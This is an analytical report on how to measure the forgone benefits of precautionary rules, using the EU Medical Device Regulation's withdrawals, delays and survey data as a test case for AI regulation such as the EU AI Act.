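# Measuring the Forgone Benefits of Precautionary AI Rules: Lessons from Europe's Medical Device Reform

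## What forgone benefits are, and why medical devices are the test case

Forgone benefits are the good that products would have done if a safety rule had not kept them off the market, delayed them or caused their withdrawal. Governments usually write safety rules after a product has hurt people, and officials can count the injured. Forgone benefits are harder to count because they are treatments that patients never had and tools that nobody got to use. Europe's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, is a recent large case in which doctors, companies and economists have tried to count them. Governments now writing safety rules for artificial intelligence face the same problem.

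A balloon used to treat unborn babies illustrates what such a loss involves. About one baby in 4,000 has a congenital diaphragmatic hernia, a hole in the diaphragm that lets abdominal organs move into the chest and leaves the lungs too little room to grow. In severe cases, surgeons can place a small balloon in the fetus's windpipe at 27 to 29 weeks of pregnancy and remove it at about 34 weeks. The balloon traps fluid in the lungs, which makes them expand. The device comes from blood-vessel medicine, and *Fetoscopic Endoluminal Tracheal Occlusion-Synergic Therapies in the Prenatal Treatment* describes its use in the windpipe as off-label, meaning outside the purposes the maker has approval for.

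The treatment works but carries risks. *Randomized Trial of Fetal Surgery for Severe Left Diaphragmatic Hernia* (Deprest, Nicolaides and colleagues, 2021) compared 40 pregnancies randomly assigned to the balloon with 40 assigned to ordinary care. Sixteen babies in the balloon group survived to leave intensive care, against six in the other group. But 75% of the mothers in the balloon group gave birth early, against 29% in the other, and two babies died because of problems in removing the balloon.

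Under the MDR, the manufacturer, Balt, had to recertify the balloon and chose not to. *Lifesaving Treatments for the Tiniest Patients* describes a "stampede" by European surgical centres to stock up in 2022. *The Fall Out of the 2017 European Medical Device Regulation* (Russo, Benachi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025 every balloon left in Europe had expired, although Balt still sold the device elsewhere. Balt agreed to supply European hospitals that obtained an exemption from their national regulator, but Russo and colleagues could offer no general procedure for getting one.

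The forgone benefit of the MDR covers only the babies who would have had the treatment under the old rules and did not get it, so the whole gap between 40% and 15% survival should not be counted as a loss. The university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, where surgeons helped to develop the technique, was still treating patients in 2025, about two-thirds of them from abroad, according to UZ Leuven's *Smart balloon avoids the need for a second surgical procedure* (2026). The hospital had also tested a new balloon that deflates when the mother walks around an MRI scanner. Calculating the forgone benefit requires knowing how many families went without the treatment, which a clinical trial cannot measure.

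Every estimate of forgone benefits therefore depends on a counterfactual, an assumption about what would have happened without the rule. Gandjour (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, models the MDR's effect on deaths in Germany and assumes the old rules would otherwise have continued. That is the natural choice, but in 2013, four years before it adopted the MDR, the EU had already tightened its requirements for the organisations that certify devices, and it might well have gone further without a new regulation.

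### Four kinds of loss

The clearest case of a forgone benefit arises when a product leaves the market. Osypka, a small German maker of devices for newborn babies, withdrew five product lines, some of which hospitals had been buying for more than 30 years. Fick (2022) reported in *Medical device makers drop products as EU law sows chaos* that, according to the owner, the firm could not afford the half a million euros a clinical study would cost. When a device disappears, patients usually get another treatment, and the forgone benefit is the difference between the two. Marc Gewillig, a children's heart specialist in Leuven, told Fick that without the right catheter he had to move a newborn to another part of the hospital and reach the heart through the groin. This delayed by 30 minutes a procedure that doctors normally perform within five minutes of birth.

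Gewillig (2024), in *Disappearing Orphan Devices*, names more than 20 such devices that manufacturers had withdrawn or were about to withdraw. Two of them, balloon catheters for newborns' hearts made by Edwards and Medtronic, might have been withdrawn whatever the EU did. Melvin, Kenny and colleagues (2022), in *Orphan Medical Devices and Pediatric Cardiology*, report that both had been recalled for technical faults.

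When a product is delayed, its forgone benefit is the good it would have done during the wait. Palliare, an Irish firm, had spent a year and a half seeking European approval for a keyhole surgery device when its chief executive spoke to Fick. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the same equipment two years earlier. The executive put the cost of European approval at about 100,000 euros and said that under the old rules a similar device had cost 15,000 euros and taken a few months.

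Products that never launch are harder to find, since no patient or doctor has missed them. Osypka spent eight years developing a stent (a small tube that holds a vessel open) for babies, and doctors used it successfully on 19 of them in a trial. The firm then did not submit an application that it expected to cost a million euros. In *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, a survey of 35 companies, six of the 26 that had planned a launch had cancelled one because of the MDR. A product that seems never to have launched can also turn out to be late. Gewillig lists the Z-6, a heart catheter, as one that its maker kept out of Europe because of the MDR's costs. But ANSM's *Cathéters d’atrioseptostomie Z-6* (2025), a notice from the French medicines and devices regulator, names a French distributor for the same catheter and reports a temporary shortage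 of it.

Finally, a product can launch in reduced form. EMA (2025), a European Medicines Agency opinion on a heart valve, explains that a certifying organisation can advise a manufacturer to accept "specific restrictions of the intended purpose" or a shorter certificate. In a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, one expert warned certifiers against ruling out a device's use in children when "maybe the danger isn't there". A count of products on sale misses this kind of loss because the product is still counted. The loss could be large in children's heart medicine, where, according to Gewillig, doctors use a device off-label in 63% of patients.

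### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by refusing a useful one. Approving a useful product late also deprives people of its benefits for as long as the delay lasts.

The balloon trial helps explain why regulators notice wrongful approvals more. Two babies in the balloon group died because of problems in removing the device, and their doctors know which two. Now suppose that 100 similar pregnancies go without the treatment. At the trial's survival rates, 85 of the babies die, compared with 60 if they had been treated. The balloon would have saved 25 of them, but nobody can say which 25. Each family has lost a child to a severe birth defect, as families did before the treatment existed, and none of them can show that a rule was the cause.

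People injured by a bad product can sue and talk to journalists, and parliaments hold inquiries on their behalf. The MDR followed a scandal over French breast implants. The duties of certifying organisations can add to the imbalance. Gewillig, who discloses financial ties to several device makers, complains that Europe's certifiers answer only for safety and, unlike the FDA, have no obligation to get a good device to patients within a reasonable time. Certifiers can also face pressure to be lenient, since manufacturers pay for their own assessments. Gewillig himself describes the pre-MDR system as too easy and vulnerable to fraud.

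Efforts to measure the harm from wrongful refusals go back to the American "drug lag" debate of the 1970s. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Clinical pharmacologist William Wardell's *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) compared the drugs introduced in the two countries over the following decade. Many drugs reached British patients first, and nearly four times as many were on sale only in Britain as only in the United States.

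The economist Sam Peltzman used a different counterfactual in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He fitted a statistical model to the years before 1962, used it to project how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards without the law, and found that fewer than half that many did. He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to buyers beyond their price, and concluded that the law had cost consumers more than it saved them.

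Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), found that research productivity had also dropped in Britain, though less steeply, which suggests that the law explains only part of the American decline. The value of a missing drug was also uncertain. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save about ten thousand American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker took it off general sale. With medical devices, it is likewise hard to tell how much of a decline to blame on the rule and how good the missing products were.

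### How the MDR works

EU law sorts medical devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the highest. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that most class I devices meet the rules. For the higher classes, they must apply to a notified body, an independent organisation, usually private and for-profit, that a government has designated to certify devices. *Orphan and paediatric medical devices in Europe* (Melvin, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The manufacturer designs and tests the device, and if a study in patients is needed before certification, a national authority and an ethics committee must approve it. The notified body then reviews the technical file, the clinical evidence and the manufacturer's quality controls. If the review succeeds, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

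The MDR kept this structure from the Directives, the EU device rules of the 1990s, but raised the standard of proof. Under the Directives, a high-risk device could reach patients based on laboratory tests or a claim that it was equivalent to an existing device. Under the MDR, notified bodies ask for more clinical data before and after launch. The EU also moved some types of device into higher classes (up-classification).

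Manufacturers find the process expensive and hard to predict. When Melvin and Kenny's group wrote in 2022, a company could not get advice from a notified body before applying, and the notified body would typically reject an application if questions remained after three rounds. One American firm, NuMED, told the group that assessing a newborn heart catheter cost about 136,000 euros every five years and took 18 to 24 months in the EU, compared with a single small-business fee of about 3,000 euros and a 30-day review in the United States.

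Unlike many safety reforms, the MDR also applies to products already on sale. When the United States first regulated devices in 1976, it let existing ones stay on the market. The MDR lets the maker of a device approved under the Directives, known as a legacy device, keep selling it during a transition period, but the maker must obtain a new certificate before the period ends.

Notified bodies could not keep up. They also had to requalify, and by July 2022 only 31 had done so, compared with 96 at one point under the Directives. In December 2022, Fick reported that the EU had about 25,000 old certificates and that notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 new ones. In 2023 lawmakers extended the transition period, citing the risk of shortages. The extension did not change the MDR's requirements, according to EUbusiness. To benefit from it, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by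 May 2024 and sign a contract with one by September 2024. The new deadlines depend on the class of device, according to a notice from the Romanian regulator, ANMDMR (2023).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 April 2017 | The EU adopts the MDR |
| 25 May 2017 | The MDR enters into force |
| 26 May 2020 | Original date of application, which the EU postpones by a year because of the pandemic |
| 26 May 2021 | The MDR begins to apply |
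| 26 May 2024 | Original end of the transition period for legacy devices |
| 31 December 2027 | Extended deadline for class III devices and most class IIb implants |
| 31 December 2028 | Extended deadline for other class IIb devices, class IIa devices, sterile or measuring class I devices, and devices that the MDR moved to a higher class |

The rules may change again before those deadlines. The European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying them, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

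### The AI rules in question

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses many of the same procedures as the EU's medical device rules. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that already need outside checks, or if people use it for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending or policing. Its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, keep technical records and logs, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and security. Before sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment and carry the CE mark, although for many uses the provider may do the assessment itself. Medical devices that contain AI can fall under both laws.

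Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. They must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

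The United States has formally taken a lighter approach. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the outcome as licensing in practice. A 30-day wait would be a delay in the sense above, while the costs of the European duties could lead a company to withdraw a system, hold it back or sell it with fewer functions.

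### Why use the MDR as the comparison

Forgone benefits are easier to measure for the MDR than for most safety rules. The MDR changed the law across the world's second-largest medical device market on a date known in advance, while other countries kept their own rules and can serve as a comparison. Because existing products had to qualify again, many of the losses involve devices that doctors had used for years and researchers had sometimes tested in randomised trials, whereas an AI model that a company never releases has no such record.

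The record for devices also has gaps. The extensions spread the MDR's effects over years, and the pandemic fell in the middle of them. Melvin and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that no one knows how many orphan devices have disappeared from the market. EU guidance defines these as devices that treat, diagnose or prevent conditions affecting no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU, with further criteria about the lack of alternatives. AI models also differ from heart catheters in ways that could undermine the comparison, such as how quickly newer models replace older ones. The comparison will need a separate test once the device evidence is in place.

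## Counting the devices withdrawn from the EU market

Nobody has a complete list of the devices on sale in the EU, now or before the MDR, so nobody can count withdrawals by comparing lists. Researchers and trade associations have instead asked manufacturers what they stopped selling. Most of the resulting figures are shares of firms, which readers can easily mistake for shares of devices. Notified bodies and regulators keep fuller records, but these cover certificates and supply warnings, and a device can leave the market without appearing in either.

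### What manufacturers reported

The European Commission funds the most regular of the surveys. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) covers 213 companies, which the institute and two consulting firms surveyed between January and March 2026. Of these companies, 152 made medical devices, and the others made laboratory tests or represented foreign manufacturers in the EU. Among the 152 device makers, 73 (48%) said they had stopped producing, marketing or supplying some devices to the EU market since 2021.

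The team also asked firms why they withdrew devices, and firms could give several reasons. Forty-six of the 73 said the product's revenue did not justify the cost of getting it approved again under the MDR. Low sales (37 firms) and low profitability (19) came next, followed by plans to replace the device with a newer one (16) and products at the end of their life (14). One firm mentioned recalls or safety concerns. Five said the withdrawals affected niche or orphan devices.

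The 30% figure (46 of 152 firms) is a better starting point than 48% for estimating the MDR's effect. However, a firm that named the cost of re-approval may also have named low sales, and the MDR may only have hastened the withdrawal of a product already in decline. The single mention of safety also needs careful interpretation, because firms have little reason to volunteer that a product was unsafe. One respondent wrote that it did not have enough clinical data on a class III device, and that revenue from products such as absorbable bone screws could not pay for the studies. The firm's problem was cost, but nobody knows what the studies would have found.

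When the Austrian National Public Health Institute ran the survey a year earlier, 78 of 161 device makers, also 48%, had stopped selling at least one device. Nine of the 78 said the withdrawn devices included niche ones. The match between the two years is weaker confirmation than it looks, because 57% of the firms in the newer round had taken part before. The question also covers all withdrawals since 2021, so a firm that dropped a device in 2022 should answer yes every year. If more firms had begun to withdraw devices between the surveys, the share should have risen, unless the mix of respondents changed.

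The consultancy EY, also working for the Commission, got a higher figure from a survey of 470 respondents in 2023 and 2024. According to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026), 57% said they had reduced their range of devices, and 24% said they had stopped producing devices for the EU market. EY's question covered both the MDR and the IVDR, its sister regulation for laboratory tests, which has applied since May 2022.

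The highest figure concerns orphan devices. Four German industry groups, BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, surveyed manufacturers in the summer of 2025 for *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746)* (2025). They used answers from 245 manufacturers, 209 of them headquartered in Germany. Only 22 had ever sold an orphan device, and 14 of those (64%) said they had discontinued at least one because of the regulations. The groups cite a 2023 survey by DIHK, the German federation of chambers of commerce, as support, but it is not an independent check because MedicalMountains and SPECTARIS also sponsored it.

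The industry association MedTech Europe has also asked manufacturers about their plans. In its survey (MedTech Europe, 2022), more than half of respondents planned to reduce their range, and those firms planned to drop 33% of their devices. If they sold as many devices on average as the other respondents, the plans would have removed about 17% of all respondents' devices. Some may have changed their plans after the 2023 extension gave them until 2027 or 2028 to comply. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) cites a 2024 MedTech Europe survey in which 52% of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices to the MDR and 29% intended to move none.

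In MedTech Europe's 2022 report, "up to 30%" is the share of small and medium-sized firms that still had no notified body. Some forecasts give the same figure for the share of devices that could leave the market, but the report's figure doesn't predict withdrawals, because a firm without a notified body may find one later or may lose its products.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
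| MedTech Europe, 2022 | Manufacturers | More than 50% planned to cut their range; these firms planned to drop 33% of their devices |
| EY, 2023–24, as described by RAPS | 470 respondents | 57% had cut their range because of the MDR or IVDR |
| Austrian National Public Health Institute, data to October 2024 | 161 device makers | 48% had stopped selling some devices since 2021, for any reason |
| BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, summer 2025 | 245 manufacturers, including 22 with orphan devices | 64% of the 22 had dropped an orphan device because of the MDR or IVDR |
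| Austrian National Public Health Institute, data to October 2025 | 152 device makers | 48% had stopped selling some devices since 2021, for any reason |

### Why the figures disagree

The share of firms that have withdrawn products is a very poor guide to the share of products withdrawn. If 100 firms sell ten products each and 48 of them drop one product, the survey result is 48%, but the loss is 48 of 1,000 products, or 4.8%. If the same 48 firms drop five products each, the survey result is still 48%, but the loss is 24%. The question in the Commission-funded survey was whether firms had stopped selling "some devices", so its 48% is compatible with either loss.

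Counting devices directly also requires deciding what counts as one device. The Austrian National Public Health Institute used catalogue numbers, and each size or variant of a product can have its own. If a firm sells nine products in a single version each and a bone screw in 100 sizes, dropping the screw removes one of its ten products but 100 of its 109 catalogue numbers.

Totals based on catalogue numbers can therefore vary widely with the choice of firms. The 161 makers in the earlier round had 212,535 devices on the market that were approved under the Directives, while the 152 makers in the later round had 134,018. This 37% drop is a poor measure of withdrawals, because the number of devices with new MDR certificates also fell between the rounds, from 137,411 to 49,671, even though the number of MDR certificates in the EU as a whole rose by about two-thirds. Most likely, a few firms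 with very large catalogues answered one year and not the next.

Nobody knows how typical the respondents are. The Commission, national authorities and industry associations passed on the survey link, and the team also posted it on LinkedIn, so there is no way to calculate a response rate. Firms that have suffered under the MDR may be keener to answer, which would push the figure up, but firms that closed or left Europe altogether are unlikely to answer, which would push it down. The mix of countries is also odd, with 43 of the 213 firms from Spain and 37 from Germany, although German industry groups say German manufacturers account for almost half of the EU industry's turnover.

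Firm size matters too. In the EY study, 69% of large companies had cut their range, against 13% of small and medium-sized ones. At those rates, an overall figure of 57% would require about four-fifths of the firms to be large. In the Austrian institute's latest sample, only 36 of the 152 device makers (24%) had 250 or more employees. At EY's two rates, about 26% of the firms in that sample would have cut their range.

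That makes the institute's 48% look high. Even if all 36 of its large firms had stopped selling a device, 37 of its 116 smaller firms must have too, which is 32% and far above EY's 13%. Part of the difference is that EY asked about cuts firms made because of the regulations, while the institute asked about any device a firm had stopped selling. The institute's count therefore includes products near the end of their life or about to be replaced by a new version.

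The sponsors' interests are another reason for caution. The German industry groups state that they wanted evidence "in support of a revision proposal", and their question about orphan devices named the regulations as the cause. Firms that want lighter rules had an incentive to say yes. Their answers may still be true, since a manufacturer knows better than anyone why it dropped a product, and its account may be the only evidence there is. But nobody checked the answers against sales records or asked the firms what they would have done under the old rules.

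The industry groups' 64% and the Austrian institute's 7% for niche devices (5 of 73 firms) differ mostly because they have different denominators. The industry groups counted how many of the firms that had sold orphan devices had dropped one. The institute counted how many of the firms that had dropped any device had dropped a niche one. Both figures can therefore be right. Firms with orphan devices made up 9% of the German-language sample. If they also made up 9% of the institute's 2024 sample, about 14 of its 161 firms had such devices. Applying the 64% rate to those 14 gives nine firms that dropped one, which matches the institute's count. The same calculation for the 2025 sample also gives about nine, but the institute found five.

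Even if the 22 firms had been a random sample of all orphan-device makers, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 43% and 80%, because the sample is so small.

### How much a small sample can show

The 152 device makers had submitted 1,319 applications under the MDR by the end of October 2025. Notified bodies had received 33,107 in total, so the survey covers about 4% of applications. Device makers and notified bodies may count applications differently, and applications are only a rough guide to market size, but 4% is good enough for an illustration.

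Suppose that the surveyed part of the market contains 4% of all firms, that 48% of those firms have dropped a device, and that nothing is known about the rest. If no other firm has dropped a device, the true share is 48% of 4%, or about 2%. If every other firm has dropped one, the true share is that 2% plus the remaining 96%, or about 98%. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that between 2% and 98% of firms have dropped a device.

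For a random sample of 152 firms, the usual margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, giving a range of 40% to 56%. That calculation assumes that each firm was equally likely to answer, which is plainly untrue here.

Assumptions about the missing firms can narrow the range, but the result then depends mostly on those assumptions. If between 20% and 60% of the missing firms are assumed to have dropped a device, the overall share comes out between 21% and 60%, almost the same range. Estimating the share of products withdrawn requires another assumption. If each firm that dropped anything dropped one product in ten, the range of 2% to 98% for firms becomes roughly 0.2% to 9.8% for products.

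A larger survey of the same kind would narrow the bounds only slowly. At 20% coverage and the same 48% answer, they would still run from about 10% to 90%. A random sample, with follow-up of firms that did not reply, would help far more, even if it were no bigger than the present one.

### Certificates and supply warnings

The Austrian National Public Health Institute also surveys notified bodies, all of which answer. Its newest round, which runs to 28 February 2026, includes all 53, although the institute reused older figures for one that had changed owner. By that date the bodies had received 32,898 applications under the MDR and issued 18,010 certificates. At the end of April 2022, 25,034 certificates issued under the Directives were still valid.

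The institute's separate count of first-time certificates includes 6,373 for manufacturers' quality systems and 3,291 for products, a total of 9,664, or 39% of the 25,034 old certificates. Comparing all 18,010 new certificates with the old ones gives 72%, which is misleading because many of the new certificates are not first certificates.

Application counts suggest that fewer old certificates lack a successor. Of the 32,898 applications, notified bodies classed 9,724 as changes to existing MDR certificates. The remaining 23,174 equal 93% of the number of old certificates. The same survey can therefore suggest that 7%, 28% or 61% of old certificates have no successor, depending on which count is used.

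None of the three figures is an estimate of lost devices. The applications include some that notified bodies later refused or manufacturers withdrew, and a firm that switches to another notified body may be counted twice. They also include devices that never had a certificate before, because they are new or because the MDR moved them into a higher class. In the survey of manufacturers, such devices accounted for 9% of applications.

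Certificates also vary in scope. One can cover a manufacturer's whole quality system, a single product or a group of similar products. A firm can discontinue half of the products in a group and still get a new certificate for the rest, so a count of certificates will not show the loss. The count also falls when a firm combines two old certificates into one, even though no product has been lost.

The starting count of 25,034 was also taken late. By April 2022 the MDR had been law for five years and had applied for 11 months, so the count excludes any certificates that firms had already let lapse.

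Changes in how certificates are counted can alter the total as much as the effects people are looking for. Between October and December 2025, the number of first-time quality-system certificates fell from 7,069 to 6,060 because a few notified bodies had changed how they counted. A few bodies can shift the total this much because certification is concentrated. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, reports in its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) that two of its 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300.

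Team-NB's figures also provide a partial cross-check on the Commission-funded study. The association counted 17,260 certificates at the end of 2025 and estimates that its members account for 81% of the study's total. These figures are inconsistent if both cover only the MDR, since 17,260 is 96% of 18,010. Team-NB's count probably includes certificates for laboratory tests, which would bring the ratio down to about 85%.

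Refusals explain few of the missing devices. Notified bodies had refused 989 applications by February 2026, about 3% of the total, most often because the device was outside the body's remit or the application was incomplete. Manufacturers can reapply in either case. Manufacturers usually decide to withdraw devices themselves, and may do so before applying. Osypka withdrew its devices for newborns in this way.

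Since January 2025, Article 10a of the MDR has provided another source of official data. It requires manufacturers to give advance warning if they expect to interrupt or stop supply of a device and this could seriously harm patients or public health. By the time of the European Commission's evaluation in December 2025, authorities had received about 40 warnings, a count that also covers laboratory tests. About 13 concerned devices with no alternative.

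The forty warnings are best read as a count of the harmful interruptions that manufacturers foresaw and reported in less than a year. Total withdrawals were probably much higher, since 73 of only 152 firms in a survey had stopped selling something. The law requires a warning only when serious harm is foreseeable, and most withdrawn products probably have substitutes. The Irish regulator, HPRA, explains in *Interruptions or discontinuations of medical device or IVD supply* that manufacturers make this judgement themselves. A firm that sells a catheter to a handful of hospitals may not know what the surgeons would do without it. Earlier shortages are also missing from the count. European hospitals were already stocking up on Balt's fetal balloon in 2022, more than two years before any manufacturer had to send a warning.

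### The missing baseline

The European Commission concludes that it is "not possible at this stage to credibly estimate" how far the regulations alone have affected the availability of devices, even though its evaluation accompanies a proposal to loosen the rules, partly because of shortages. The evaluation gives several reasons why the effect cannot be estimated, and the most basic is that nobody knows how many devices were on sale before the regulations.

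Under the Directives, the EU's central databank held limited information on some class I devices, and neither doctors nor the public could see it. Several member states built their own registers, which were partly incompatible. The evaluation cites a World Health Organization figure of more than two million medical technologies in Europe, which is far too rough to show a fall of a few per cent.

The new database, EUDAMED, should eventually give each device that meets the MDR its own identifier. Manufacturers could register devices voluntarily from 2021, and the Commission set 28 May 2026 as the date registration becomes mandatory. Once devices are registered, the database will show which are on sale and which are later withdrawn. It cannot show what was on sale in 2017 or 2021, so most of the question of how many devices have been withdrawn will stay open unless someone reconstructs the old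 market from hospital purchasing records or company catalogues.

A baseline must also include the normal rate of withdrawal, since manufacturers withdrew products under the Directives too. They withdrew some because the evidence behind them proved too weak, and others because a better model had become available. According to the evaluation, comparable data on those earlier withdrawals were limited.

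Withdrawals of laboratory tests suggest how high ordinary product turnover can be. Of the 49 test makers in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's latest survey, 30 (61%) had stopped selling some products since 2022. Nineteen of the 30 named low sales and 17 named replacement by a newer product. None said that revenue did not justify re-approval under the IVDR, the new regulation for tests. The sample is tiny, and that regulation has deadlines as late as 2029, so test makers are not a clean comparison group. Still, ordinary turnover could explain a good part of the 48% among device makers.

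Other events also make it harder to isolate the reform's effect on withdrawals. The pandemic and supply problems occurred in the same years, and the evaluation treats changes in demand as another influence. Three-quarters of the firms in the German-language survey reported supply-chain problems over the previous five years. The market as a whole has kept growing, by an average of 6% a year over the past decade, but that figure measures spending, which can rise even as the number of products falls.

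The count is also unfinished. In October 2025, 38% of device makers in the institute's survey had new certificates for at most a tenth of the products they meant to carry over to the MDR, while 35% had certificates for more than nine-tenths. Many firms have yet to pay the remaining cost of moving an old product to the MDR, and withdrawals may cluster around the deadlines at the end of the transition period. The Commission-funded study's contract ran only to June 2026, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study MD Availability* page, so the study will not record those withdrawals unless somebody renews it.

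### What hospitals and doctors noticed

BioMed Alliance (2023), a group of European medical societies, asked clinicians in August and September 2022 whether devices they normally used had become unavailable. It ran the survey with societies for heart medicine and orthopaedics and received 314 replies.

The clinicians also reported the reasons companies gave them. In 23% of cases there was no reason or it was unknown. Trouble with certification or the MDR accounted for 16%, lack of capacity at notified bodies for 10%, and a decision to discontinue the device for 18%. Material shortages, shipping, the pandemic, technical faults and lack of stock together made up 31%.

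BioMed Alliance concludes that most of the reasons for withdrawal relate to the MDR. This holds only if one counts unexplained decisions to discontinue as caused by the MDR and excludes cases with no reason given. Reasons that explicitly mention certification or notified bodies make up 26%, compared with 31% that clearly have other causes.

Later figures on shortages are just as mixed. According to the European Commission's evaluation, almost 60% of health professionals had faced shortages in the previous three years, and 61% of European hospital pharmacists reported them in their hospitals. Of the 16 members of the public who answered the same question in a consultation, 15 had noticed no problem, but patients rarely know which device a surgeon would have preferred. The percentages also do not separate shortages, which can be temporary, from withdrawals, which are usually permanent.

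Unlike the percentages, case reports can show which device was withdrawn, who needed it and what doctors used instead. Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, is one of the better documented cases. In *Medical device regulation and dialysis practice*, Meijers, Shroff and colleagues (2025) reviewed dialysis equipment for a working group of the European Renal Association and found that the situation varied widely.

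Suppliers offer more than 300 kinds of filter, enough to suit the vast majority of patients. But since the EU adopted the MDR, companies have stopped selling several machines for pumping the blood and controlling the treatment that once had a large share of the market. By September 2025 only a few machines had new certificates. Others were still waiting for theirs and remained on sale under the transition rules. Adults still have a choice of machines, but a smaller one than before.

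Some specialised products have become hard to find. Doctors treat certain kinds of poisoning by passing the patient's blood through a charcoal cartridge, and several traditional suppliers no longer sell these cartridges in the EU. New suppliers, mainly from China, are entering the market, so the gap may close. If it does, the forgone benefit would be whatever patients lost before then.

Meijers and colleagues criticise the MDR but acknowledge that its effects are difficult to separate from those of high labour costs and rising energy and material prices. Ownership has also played a part. One large dialysis company with a private equity owner has withdrawn most of its range for long-term patients from western Europe, and the article does not attribute this to the MDR. Some of the evidence on companies' motives comes from informal conversations between the doctors and the manufacturers, who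 have an interest in blaming the rules.

The most serious shortage affects small children. No dialysis machine now on sale is labelled for children who weigh less than 10 kg, so doctors treat them off-label with equipment designed for larger patients. Many machines can remove 20 to 50 millilitres an hour more or less fluid than intended. Over a four-hour session, an error of 50 millilitres an hour would add up to 200 millilitres, and a child of 5 kg has about 400 millilitres of blood. Removing too much fluid can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure or a stroke.

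The tubing and filters are too large as well, so staff routinely have to fill them with donor blood before each session. Children on long-term dialysis commonly have four or five sessions a week for months. Each new donor adds to the risk of infection and of antibodies that make it harder to find a matching kidney later. Haemodiafiltration, a form of dialysis that improves survival in adults, is unavailable to children under 10 kg, and only one machine provides it for those between 10 and 15 kg.

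It is harder to say how much of this is due to withdrawals. The 10 kg figure describes the market in 2025, and counting it as a loss would require a list of the machines that carried such a label before the MDR. Part of the doctors' complaint is that nobody develops suitable machines, because approval costs too much for a product that sells in small numbers. A count of withdrawals would not include machines that were never developed.

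Gewillig's list of more than 20 children's heart devices comes closer to a true count, but it also shows that a count can be a poor measure of loss. Twenty devices would be about 0.015% of the 134,018 catalogue entries in the latest survey of manufacturers. A fall that small would not show up in any figure above, even if each of the 20 devices had been a newborn's only option.

A withdrawn device can still reach some patients through a national exemption, the route that Balt offers for its fetal balloon. The European Commission has counted 750 such exemptions under the MDR since 2020. They cover fewer than 750 devices, because several countries have often exempted the same product separately. Some may also have covered emergency supplies during the pandemic. Hospitals with an exemption can keep using a device that a survey of manufacturers could list as withdrawn. Patients in countries where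 nobody applied for an exemption may have to travel for treatment or go without it.

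## Measuring delays and products never launched

Doctors remember a withdrawn device and hospitals have the old invoices, but a device that was never launched leaves almost no record. Its manufacturer may have dropped the idea in a budget meeting, before building a prototype, and had no duty to tell a regulator. In *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026) reviewed 93 documents on the European device market and found no observations of such products in any of them.

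Delays are a little easier to study than products that never launched, because a late product eventually gets a dated certificate. But researchers can still only guess when it would have arrived under the Directives.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence: how long certification takes, where firms launch new products first, which launches they say they cancelled, and how much they patent, test and invest before any launch.

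### How long certification takes

The Austrian National Public Health Institute asked both notified bodies and manufacturers how much time usually passes between signing a contract and issuing the certificate. The answers below are for certificates that cover a quality system and a product together, for the period up to October 2025.

| Time from contract to certificate | Notified bodies | Manufacturers |
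|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 0% | 6% |
| 6–12 months | 11% | 18% |
| 13–18 months | 53% | 21% |
| 19–24 months | 28% | 21% |
| Over 24 months | 8% | 33% |

More than half of the manufacturers said the process takes more than 18 months, compared with 36% of the notified bodies. For certificates that cover only the quality system, the gap is wider, at 45% compared with 6%.

Both groups may be answering honestly. The institute counted one answer per notified body, so a body with 50 certificates counts as much as one with 1,000. Some of the manufacturers' answers must also be forecasts or impressions, because only 87 of the 152 device makers had received an MDR certificate but 108 gave a time for getting one.

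The question also leaves out the time before the contract. Among manufacturers, 42% said that more than three months pass between the application and the contract, compared with 17% of notified bodies, and 39% of manufacturers said they need over a year to prepare the application. If a firm spends nine months preparing, three waiting for a contract and 20 waiting for the certificate, the process takes 32 months, but the usual figure covers only the last 20.

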